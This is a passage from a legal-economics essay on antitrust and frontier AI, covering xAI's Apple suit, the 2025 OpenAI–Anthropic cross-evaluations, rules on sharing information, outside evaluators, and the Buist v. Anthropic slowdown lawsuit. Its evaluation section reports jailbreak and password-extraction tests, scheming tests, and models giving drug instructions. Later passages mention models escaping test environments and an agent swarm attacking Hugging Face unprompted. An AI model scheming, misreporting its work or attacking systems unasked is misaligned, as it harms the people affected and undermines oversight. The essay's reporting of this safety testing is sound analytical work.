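The rest can come from usage data. Only recent iPhones can send questions to ChatGPT through Siri, so their owners can be compared with owners of older iPhones. Suppose that 2% of each group used Grok each week before the deal, and that a year later 3% of owners of recent phones and 3.2% of owners of older ones did. Everything that affected both groups, such as a better Grok or more publicity, cancels out, and the deal seems to have reduced Grok's weekly use among owners of recent phones by 0.2 percentage points. People who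 buy new phones differ from those who keep old ones, so an economist would want to check that Grok's use had grown at the same rate in both groups before December 2024. But the comparison doesn't require defining the chatbot market, and either side can run it.

### Easy to plead, hard to prove

The obvious objection is that any losing competitor can say it would have innovated more if a rival had behaved better. Courts can at least check a claim about prices against invoices. A claim about lost quality or research needs only a plausible story to survive a motion to dismiss, and then both sides spend months searching executives' emails. The iPhone suit fits this description rather well. The judge let it past the motion to dismiss in a few sentences, and the main defendant settled in secret before anybody tested the evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement reflects a strong claim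 or just the cost of continuing the case.

Europe has tried to avoid the problem by not requiring proof of harm. The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms, normally once a service passes thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, as Constantin (2026) notes in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. But the European Commission has never designated one, and in April 2026 it concluded that the Act needed no amendment to deal with AI. Fixed thresholds remove the need to argue about harm, but someone still has to decide which assistants to cover and whether a user count is a meaningful test.

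American courts have long accepted direct evidence of harm, including harm unrelated to price. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies, which wanted them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's decision against the dentists even though the FTC had not proved that anyone's bill had gone up. The dentists had withheld a service that customers wanted, and evidence of that actual effect made a detailed market analysis unnecessary.

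The *Microsoft* court also acknowledged that Netscape might never have become a serious rival to Windows, even without the misconduct. The judges said that a plaintiff need not reconstruct that hypothetical market, because the defendant's own conduct caused the uncertainty and a strict rule would reward companies for crushing rivals early. For liability, it was enough that the conduct seemed reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. The judges wanted firmer proof before they would break up the company.

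One precedent helps plaintiffs challenging a restraint among rivals, and the other helps those suing a proven monopolist, but xAI's case involves neither. The dentists competed with one another, whereas Apple and OpenAI were not selling the same thing, so under *American Express* xAI still has to define a market. Microsoft's share was above 95% and had stayed there for years. To use that case's more generous rule about hypothetical worlds, xAI would first have to show that OpenAI has a durable monopoly in chatbots, which would mean relying again on the 80% figure, despite its problems.

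## Shared safety testing: the 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic evaluations

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. The two companies sell competing models, so their agreement was horizontal, but it raised about as little antitrust concern as a horizontal agreement can. Closer cooperation would be more useful for safety, but it would also require the companies to tell each other more about their plans.

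### What the companies tested

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models. All the models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed Claude through a public API and used its in-house tests almost unchanged.

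One of the four areas OpenAI tested was whether a model keeps following the instructions of the business that deploys it when a user tries to talk it out of them. In the simplest version, testers hid a password in the instructions and then tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores.

The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers. They disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The two Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, and their most common weakness was a harmful request rephrased as a question about the past. But OpenAI's staff reread the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure.

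The results differed most on hallucination, the invention of false facts. With web browsing off, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more things up.

The last area was scheming, which covers lying to users, hiding abilities and cheating on a task. OpenAI built 13 scenarios and ran each one 100 times. One scenario gave a model an impossible programming task to see whether it would report the task as done. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 (with step-by-step reasoning on) schemed more. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost equally.

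*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (Techzine, 2025) reports that Anthropic found none of the OpenAI models seriously misaligned, meaning that none seemed to pursue aims its makers had not intended. Anthropic rated o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

Neither company seems to have explained why it kept unreleased models out. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared regulators, but this is a guess, and commercial secrecy would be a simpler explanation. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, so the model was still a valuable secret during the tests. Few companies would let a rival examine such a product weeks before its launch, even if they saw no antitrust risk.

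### The three steps applied

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly had an agreement, since each relaxed safeguards for the other, but it hardly restrained trade. Neither company promised to charge more, sell less or stay away from a customer, so the per se rule does not apply, and a plaintiff would have to proceed under the rule of reason.

The plaintiff might be able to show market power. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, OpenAI and Anthropic were the two leaders in large companies' API use, with a combined 57%, so a judge could well let the case continue. However, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March 2026 and saw no concentration problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

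The plaintiff would then need some evidence that the tests harmed competition. It is hard to think of any, so the plaintiff would lose at this first step. Each company learned about products that anyone could already rent. The published findings also don't fit the least bad theory of harm, that companies reviewing each other will go easy and give customers flattering reports. OpenAI reported that Claude often refused to answer, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's models would help people make drugs.

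If the case did reach the second step, the companies would have a good justification, because testing gives buyers better information about products, which helps competition. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 hard questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A hospital would probably prefer the first, and a buyer who wants the most correct answers would probably prefer the second, but both need to know the difference before they buy. Under *Professional Engineers*, the companies could not rely on a bare claim that safety is good for the public.

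At the third step, the plaintiff would have to suggest a less restrictive way of getting the same benefit, and here there is no restriction to loosen. Different terms could create one. If each company gave the other two weeks to correct errors before publication, the delay would be easy to defend. But if each could veto the other's report, customers would lose the unflattering results, and the companies would struggle to justify the veto.

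### When sharing information is itself illegal

An exchange of information between competitors can be evidence of a secret agreement on prices, as one of the plus factors that courts look for. It can also violate Section 1 by itself, even if the competitors agreed only to share the information.

The leading example is *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969). Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes shipped about 90% of the boxes from plants in the southeastern United States. When one asked another what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the other answered and expected the same in return. Nobody promised to match the price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation. The boxes were much alike, a few sellers dominated, and buyers ordered only what they needed, so a seller who knew a rival's price tended to match it instead of going well below it. Three justices dissented, and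 their view had some support, since prices in the region had been falling gradually and the number of manufacturers had risen from 30 to 51 in eight years.

*Container* left lawyers unsure whether exchanging prices was illegal per se. The Court answered in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). Makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering, and argued that they needed the calls to comply with a law against price discrimination. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse, but it held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. It also said that exchanges of information are not illegal per se, because they sometimes make a market work better. Judges should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged, of which current prices are the most dangerous.

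In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that had shared details of what they paid their professional staff, an appeals court listed factors for judging exchanges of information between competitors. An exchange is more suspicious when the information concerns the present or future, when it identifies particular companies or deals, and when it is not public. The court also considered whether sellers (or in that case employers) could easily coordinate in that market.

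Frontier AI has few sellers, as the box industry did. Its products differ more than boxes do and change every few months, so it is harder to match a rival's offer. But release timing is easier to coordinate than price, because a developer only has to know that it can safely wait.

### From test methods to release dates

Sharing the tests themselves is the least risky way to go beyond the 2025 exercise. If Anthropic gives OpenAI its scheming scenarios, both companies save money and their results become easier to compare. OpenAI wrote most of its scenarios to make its own models fail, which is one reason it warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

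Pooled research can still raise antitrust problems. American carmakers had researched exhaust controls together since the 1950s. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest and their trade association, alleging that they had used the project to avoid competing on pollution equipment and had agreed that none would install a new device before the others. They settled without a trial and accepted a court order against such agreements. The research was probably lawful, but the alleged agreement to hold back its results was a problem. AI developers would face the same problem if they agreed to adopt no safeguard until everyone was ready.

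Incident reports contain more sensitive material. A developer might tell its rivals about a new jailbreak, a model that escaped its test environment, or a customer who seems to be copying the model by distillation. The natural place to share such reports is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

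*Cement Manufacturers* (1925) is a helpful precedent for the first of those conversations. Builders had been ordering cement at a fixed price for a named job, and some ordered more than the job needed when prices rose. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts to catch the cheating, and the Supreme Court found no violation. *Container* kept this exception for sharing information to prevent fraud. Companies that distil a rival's model often use false accounts, so sharing the signs of such accounts looks much like what the cement manufacturers did.

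Joint countermeasures are riskier. If each developer looks at a shared warning and decides for itself whether to close an account, the developers have not agreed to refuse a customer. If they promise one another to close every account named in a warning, a customer named by mistake could sue them for a boycott.

Testing an unreleased model shows the rival's staff what the next product can do, where it is weak and roughly when it will appear. This information concerns the future, identifies one company and is secret, so it fails every part of the *Todd* checklist. Testing before release also has a larger benefit, because a dangerous flaw is much easier to fix before thousands of businesses depend on the model.

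A court would probably weigh this exchange case by case, and the safeguards would matter a great deal. The developers would find it very hard to justify to a jury an engineer testing a rival's model and planning a competing feature soon afterward. They could restrict the testing to a small team that has no say over prices or launches, as companies already do when they plan a merger. They could also withhold the launch date, report only the dangerous findings, and publish the rest after release.

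Exchanging release dates is worse than any of these, because the testers do not need them. For example, a developer could release a model in March or work on it until September. Waiting would save it $40 million, but it would lose $100 million in sales if a rival released first. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival will, waiting loses $50 million in sales on average, so it releases in March. But if the rival privately mentions that its own model won't be ready before October, the expected loss falls to zero and the developer waits. Customers then get the model six months later, even though neither company has promised anything.

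Compute plans raise much the same concern, since a developer that knows how many chips a rival will have next year can estimate how large a model the rival can train and how many customers it can serve. Developers already announce many of their data-centre deals. A public announcement is generally safer than a private exchange, because customers can use it too and each company makes it alone. Neither reason applies to private details, such as how a rival will divide its chips between training and serving customers.

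An actual agreement to wait is at the top of the scale. A Lawfare article calls it perhaps the most valuable safety measure available and the most likely to cause antitrust trouble. Milder proposals can come close. Just Security describes companies that would like to give the government more time with a new model than the 30 days requested in a recent executive order. None wants to lose ground by going first, so they would have to coordinate, and the result could look like an output restriction.

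### The shelter that already exists

Congress addressed a similar worry with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, after American companies said that fear of lawsuits was keeping them from doing joint research while Japanese companies forged ahead. One project that helped prompt the law was MCC, a Texas consortium of computer and chip companies whose work included artificial intelligence. In 1993, Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

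The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Its definition of a joint venture covers experiments, the testing of prototypes, and the collection and exchange of research information, and Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could fit it. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who later sues them successfully over the conduct they described can recover only the actual loss, plus interest, costs and lawyers' fees, instead of treble damages. The partners' names and general objectives then appear in the *Federal Register*.

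For shared testing, the Act's limit on damages matters more than its guarantee of rule-of-reason treatment, since a court would apply that rule anyway. The Act also excludes the most contentious forms of cooperation, namely exchanges about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require, and agreements that restrict output. It could therefore cover a test of an unreleased model, but not a promise about when to release it.

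Just Security objects that safety researchers move too fast for formal contracts and notices. That seems right for a newly discovered jailbreak, but it is less convincing for an exercise like the 2025 evaluations, which the two companies planned and carried out over a summer.

A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The answer is called a business review letter. In 2000 the department told a research group for the electricity industry that it did not object to a plan for sharing computer security information, and in 2014 it gave a similar answer to a company setting up a platform for reports of cyberattacks. A letter covers only the plan as described, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. It often takes months, although in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the Covid-19 pandemic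 within a week.

The third source of comfort was the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies issued in 2000. These explained how officials would assess joint ventures and set out two safety zones. The agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration if the partners had no more than 20% of the market, or joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and motive to do similar work. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

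OpenAI and Anthropic would have been far outside the 20% zone in the market for large companies' API use, but they might have qualified for the research zone. If there are five frontier developers, as Baasch counted, and two cooperate, exactly three remain. But if the five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, a joint research project among the Frontier Model Forum's members would leave only one outside.

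The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), they said the document no longer reflected the case law, relied partly on policy statements they had since withdrawn, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal made no agreement illegal, because the guidelines had never bound a court, but it took away the only document that an in-house lawyer could use to reassure a manager.

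### What the agencies heard in 2026

On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The Justice Department asked which topics needed guidance, and gave conditional dealing with competitors, data sharing and algorithmic pricing as examples. It did not mention AI safety, but many respondents did.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the FTC, wanted more certainty about safety testing, standards and information sharing. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, proposed restoring the 20% zone and adding a 25% zone for research. It also wanted the agencies to confirm that they would judge open safety standards under the rule of reason. RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which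 work on security, also asked for guidance on AI.

The submission by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) may be the most useful for sorting these forms of cooperation. The firm wanted explicit protection for AI evaluation and for sharing information about misuse, but said that exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans should "remain highly suspect". It had an interest in opposing such exchanges, because it invests in start-ups that would suffer if the largest developers coordinated. The distinction between testing a model and discussing its launch is still sensible.

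A group of state attorneys general opposed bright-line safe harbours for information sharing and wanted officials to assess each exchange as a whole, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. Their view matters because they can sue regardless of what the federal agencies say. A fixed market-share limit would also suit AI badly, because market shares there depend so much on how they are measured.

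The agencies do not appear to have published a draft of the revision, which they were still working on in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without companies "running afoul of information-sharing", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). His remarks gave lawyers little guidance on where the limits were. In November, most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance or prompt business review letters.

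### An independent evaluator in the middle

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by giving their models to an outsider instead of to each other. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's models might act against their users or makers. It was published with a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

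A contract between a developer and an evaluator is vertical. The evaluator sells no competing model, so it can examine an unreleased one without gaining a commercial advantage, and the developer's rivals learn nothing until something is published. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to test each other's unreleased models, a plaintiff could point to METR as an existing, less restrictive alternative at the third step of the rule of reason.

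The companies could argue that a rival that builds frontier models may know about weaknesses an outsider would miss. OpenAI found it valuable that Anthropic's testers had tried scenarios outside its usual agenda, including some about whistleblowing. Outsiders also depend on the developer's permission. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A competitor has more money and its own models for comparison, but it also has a reason to make the other company look bad.

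Using an outside evaluator does not automatically make an exchange between competitors lawful, because the evaluator can carry messages between them. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer collected promises from toy makers not to sell certain toys to discount warehouses, and each maker agreed on condition that its competitors did too. The appeals court treated this as an agreement among the toy makers. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If its staff told one company that the other planned to wait until June to release a model, the companies would have exchanged a release date through a third party.

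The usual remedy for this problem is to publish only old or combined figures. From 1996 to 2023 the agencies had a safety zone for hospitals' surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five hospitals had to contribute to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. Frontier AI has too few developers for this to work well. If two developers report safety scores and the evaluator publishes only an average of 70, the one that scored 80 can work out that the other scored 60. It is better for the evaluator to keep each company's information from the others and publish its findings to everyone at once after release.

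### Fear or excuse

People who work with the developers say that antitrust fears are real. Meserole's testimony is the clearest evidence, because it identifies a specific conversation that did not happen. Just Security adds that employees often privately blame in-house lawyers. In 2014 the agencies found a similar fear in cybersecurity, where some companies were reluctant to share information about attacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. They then issued a statement of reassurance, and Congress added a statutory exemption the next year.

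Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Meserole speaks for the developers, and the *Just Security* article was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill to protect AI security cooperation. By contrast, Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

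The companies' behaviour gives some support to the sceptics. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the 2025 tests after the guidelines had been withdrawn. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. Rivalry is an obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in the same summer as the joint tests, though a report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, quotes an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, as saying that the cutoff and the tests were unrelated.

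A company that refuses to test a rival's model may both fear antitrust liability and be using it as an excuse. Suppose that testing a rival's unreleased model would be worth $1 million to the company and $50 million to the public, and that there is a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing $100 million. The expected legal cost is $2 million, so the company's lawyer is right, from the company's point of view, to say no. If the company valued its own safety benefit at $5 million, the same legal risk would not stop it. Antitrust law changes the decision only because the company gains so little from the test.

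The best evidence would be what companies do once the legal risk is gone. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, in a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), said that with legal cover companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The cybersecurity exemption of 2015 is a discouraging example. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that threat warnings shared through the government's main system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. This suggests that removing the antitrust risk is not enough to keep companies sharing. It doesn't show that the exemption failed, because the withdrawal of one large contributor explains much of the fall and companies also share warnings through other channels.

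The fear of antitrust liability is most believable when the information shared is about the future. A lawyer who refuses to let engineers discuss launch dates with a rival is giving good advice. The fear looks exaggerated for tests of released models, and a business review letter would probably settle most of it for incident reports.

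## An agreement to slow development: Buist v. Anthropic

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic publicly asked its rivals to slow development together, and the heads of three of them publicly welcomed the idea. Six days later four of their customers sued, saying this exchange was an illegal agreement under Section 1.

### From the essay to the lawsuit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the proposal on 12 September. The reasons Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

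The plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and admitted that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" without government support. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei used the essay to ask the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

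Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. Two days later, on 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). On 15 September, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI had already spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google, so those talks began before the essay. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI.

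The plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They ask for treble damages, a court order and a jury trial. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules. They also do not allege that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private deals between powerful companies would make AI more dangerous.

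To win under the per se rule, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed, that slower improvement is an output restriction, that the per se rule covers this kind of restriction, and that subscribers lost money because of it. If only the per se point fails, they can still try to win under the rule of reason.

### Whether the companies agreed

Section 1 covers open agreements as well as secret ones. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it among themselves. The Supreme Court held it was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it. A judge could read Amodei's essay the same way as the letter, because he addressed the whole industry and said that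 the plan's middle step required everyone. But the distributors then did what the letter asked, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* have much less evidence of what anyone did.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) is the leading case on what a complaint must contain. After Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, the large regional companies resisted newcomers and stayed out of one another's territories. Subscribers sued, alleging a conspiracy. They described this parallel behaviour at length but identified no meeting or promise. The Supreme Court threw the case out by seven votes to two. It held that a complaint needs enough facts to suggest that the companies made an agreement, and that parallel conduct each company would have chosen for its own reasons does not suggest one. Each telephone company had an obvious reason to resist newcomers, and former monopolists might well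 stay in their own territories and expect their neighbours to do the same. The majority also worried that weak claims would otherwise force defendants into years of expensive document searches, and that many would settle to avoid them.

The subscribers in *Twombly* did have one public statement, in which the head of the telephone company Qwest told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The justices gave the remark little weight after reading the rest of what he had said, which included a complaint that the business model for newcomers made no economic sense. A judge in *Buist* could likewise read the whole of Amodei's essay. The passage on the middle step describes what companies would need to do and the legal help they would need first, which suggests that Amodei thought they had not yet agreed.

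The plaintiffs say that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to Stan, every fact in the complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. So the subscribers in *Buist* have plenty of communication and almost no conduct, the reverse of *Twombly*, where the subscribers had plenty of parallel conduct.

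Passengers sued the four largest American airlines in 2015, after executives had praised "capacity discipline" at conferences and on investor calls and the airlines had limited the number of seats. The judge let the case go ahead in 2016, and two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million. In another case, the head of AirTran told investors in 2008 that the airline would consider charging for a first checked bag if Delta did so first. Delta announced a fee within weeks, and AirTran followed a few days later. Passengers sued and got past the motion to dismiss, but they lost after years of litigation because the evidence was as consistent with two independent decisions as with an agreement.

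The companies' best defence is that welcoming a proposal does not commit anyone to it. The Supreme Court described an agreement in *Monsanto* (1984) as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Amodei's essay gives no rate of progress, date or limit on the size of a training run, so it is hard to say what Altman, Musk and Hassabis would have had to do to keep or break a promise. The plaintiffs can answer that the law doesn't require precise terms. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* fixed prices without ever settling on a specific price. But they bought the surplus gasoline, and a court could see from the purchases what they had agreed to do.

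The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign of guilt. Amodei said that the companies would need legal cover, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for it, and the plaintiffs conclude that both men knew they were coordinating. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who ask permission to do something have usually not done it yet. Altman also said that the work of "providing this confidence" could begin without an exemption, not that OpenAI would start slowing down. In the same statement, he welcomed federal safety requirements.

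Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs. Three of the four defendants talked for several weeks, which gave them an opportunity to agree, and nobody outside knows whether they discussed the pace of development. The talks have a plausible innocent explanation, since the attack on Hugging Face had given all three a reason to discuss security, and courts don't infer an agreement from an opportunity alone. But if the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs will ask for the messages from those weeks, which could show that the essay announced a deal the companies had already made.

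The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on governments to support a worldwide slowdown of automated AI research. Under the Supreme Court's *Noerr* doctrine (1961), competitors may lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their customers. The plaintiffs therefore can't base their claim on the lobbying itself, though a court may still admit the statement as evidence of what the signers wanted.

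Motive is also evidence. The leading company gains from a slowdown because it keeps its lead and spends less to defend it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A trailing company has less to gain, unless it wants to save some of the billions that the race costs. Motive is weak evidence here without evidence of conduct, because a leader that sincerely feared its own product would also propose a slowdown.

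An offer to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 an executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only real rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and obtained a settlement in 2006, but it acted under its own statute, which private plaintiffs cannot enforce.

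Two later developments point in opposite directions. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's own steps "voluntary and unilateral", rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and asked for legislation. The middle step, which in September had called for companies to coordinate, now called for democratic governments and industry to "work together to govern the pace of AI". Amodei wrote this after the lawsuit began, so it is poor evidence of what anyone intended in September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Launching it would be conduct, but whether that helped the plaintiffs would depend on whether the standards governed how members test models or when they release them.

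### Slower improvement as an output restriction

An output restriction normally limits how much rivals sell, as when oil producers agree to pump fewer barrels and the price of each barrel rises. The companies in *Buist* have not agreed to sell fewer subscriptions or tokens, and pacing might even increase the number of tokens they sell. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing capacity to build new models and 40% to serve customers. If it moves a third of its model-building machines to serving customers, it can serve 50% more tokens while its research slows down, and a court that measured output in tokens would find that output had risen.

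The plaintiffs argue that subscribers buy a service that keeps getting better, so an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" withholds part of the product. Their argument is reasonable, because an agreement to supply something later is a traditional output restriction, and customers would otherwise have had a better model sooner. If four drug companies agreed to postpone their next medicines by a year, nobody would think it mattered that they kept selling the old ones.

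European law makes this step easier. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit or control "technical development" among those it prohibits. The European Commission relied on it in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million. Together with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, they had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Their technology could clean the exhaust better than the law required, and the agreement assured each company that the others would not compete by doing so. The Sherman Act has no such list, so American plaintiffs must argue by analogy.

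### The carmakers' agreement

The nearest American example is the 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the carmakers of agreeing to install new pollution controls at the same time. According to the government, they began in the 1950s by agreeing to share their patents with one another without charge. This removed most of the reward for inventing a better device.

The clearest example came from California, which had decided to require exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two devices. The government alleged that in early 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell the state that they could not install such controls before the 1967 models. In June the state approved four devices made by other companies, which meant that the requirement would apply to the 1966 models and the carmakers would have had to buy equipment from outsiders. By August they had announced that their own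 systems would be ready for 1966. This quick change suggests that the agreement, rather than the engineering, had caused the delay.

The case shows that the Justice Department considered an agreement about the timing of improvements to be a restraint of trade, even though the carmakers sold as many cars as before. Its authority is limited because the carmakers settled, so no judge decided whether the government's account was true or whether the per se rule applied. The department had also chosen a civil suit over a criminal prosecution.

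The carmakers' agreement also differs from the alleged one in what it delayed. The carmakers held back a device that protected the public but cost money, and few buyers would have paid extra for it. The AI developers would be holding back a product buyers want, in order to protect the public. A supporter of pacing would therefore say that the precedent condemns the opposite behaviour. The plaintiffs would say that in both cases rivals promised not to get ahead of one another. They could add that outsiders with a working device ended the carmakers' delay in 1964, and that any pact among four AI developers would give its members a reason to fear outsiders too, including those who publish their models for anyone to download.

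### Whether the per se rule applies

If all four developers promised to train no model above a certain size before 2028 and did nothing else together, the agreement would be a naked restraint. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks that a formal pause risks per se treatment for this reason.

The argument for the rule of reason depends on an unfamiliar restraint, not just an unfamiliar industry. Judges have long experience with cartels that cut production but little with agreements to improve a product more slowly. One of the few cases about a restraint of this general kind involved Detroit-area car dealers who had agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and most evenings. The dealers could still sell as many cars as they liked, but shoppers had less time to compare them. The FTC condemned the agreement after a shortened inquiry, without using the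 per se rule, and in 1992 a federal appeals court largely upheld its finding that the restraint was unreasonable.

A court seems most likely to take a quick look at a bare promise to slow down, because anybody can see what customers would lose, but a judge would hesitate to ban the promise without hearing why the companies made it. They would cite safety, and the Supreme Court's treatment of that argument in *Professional Engineers* is discouraging. An agreement to follow common test procedures, with a delay only when a model fails, has a better claim to a full inquiry, because the delay would be part of a joint project. The statements of September 2026 are too vague to place in either group, so the plaintiffs' difficulty in proving what the companies agreed to also makes it harder for them to invoke the per se rule.

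### What the subscribers lost

Unlike the plaintiffs who sued Microsoft over its contract with OpenAI, the subscribers bought directly from the companies they accuse, so the rule against claims by indirect buyers does not bar their claims. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole loss, so a Claude subscriber could also recover from Google.

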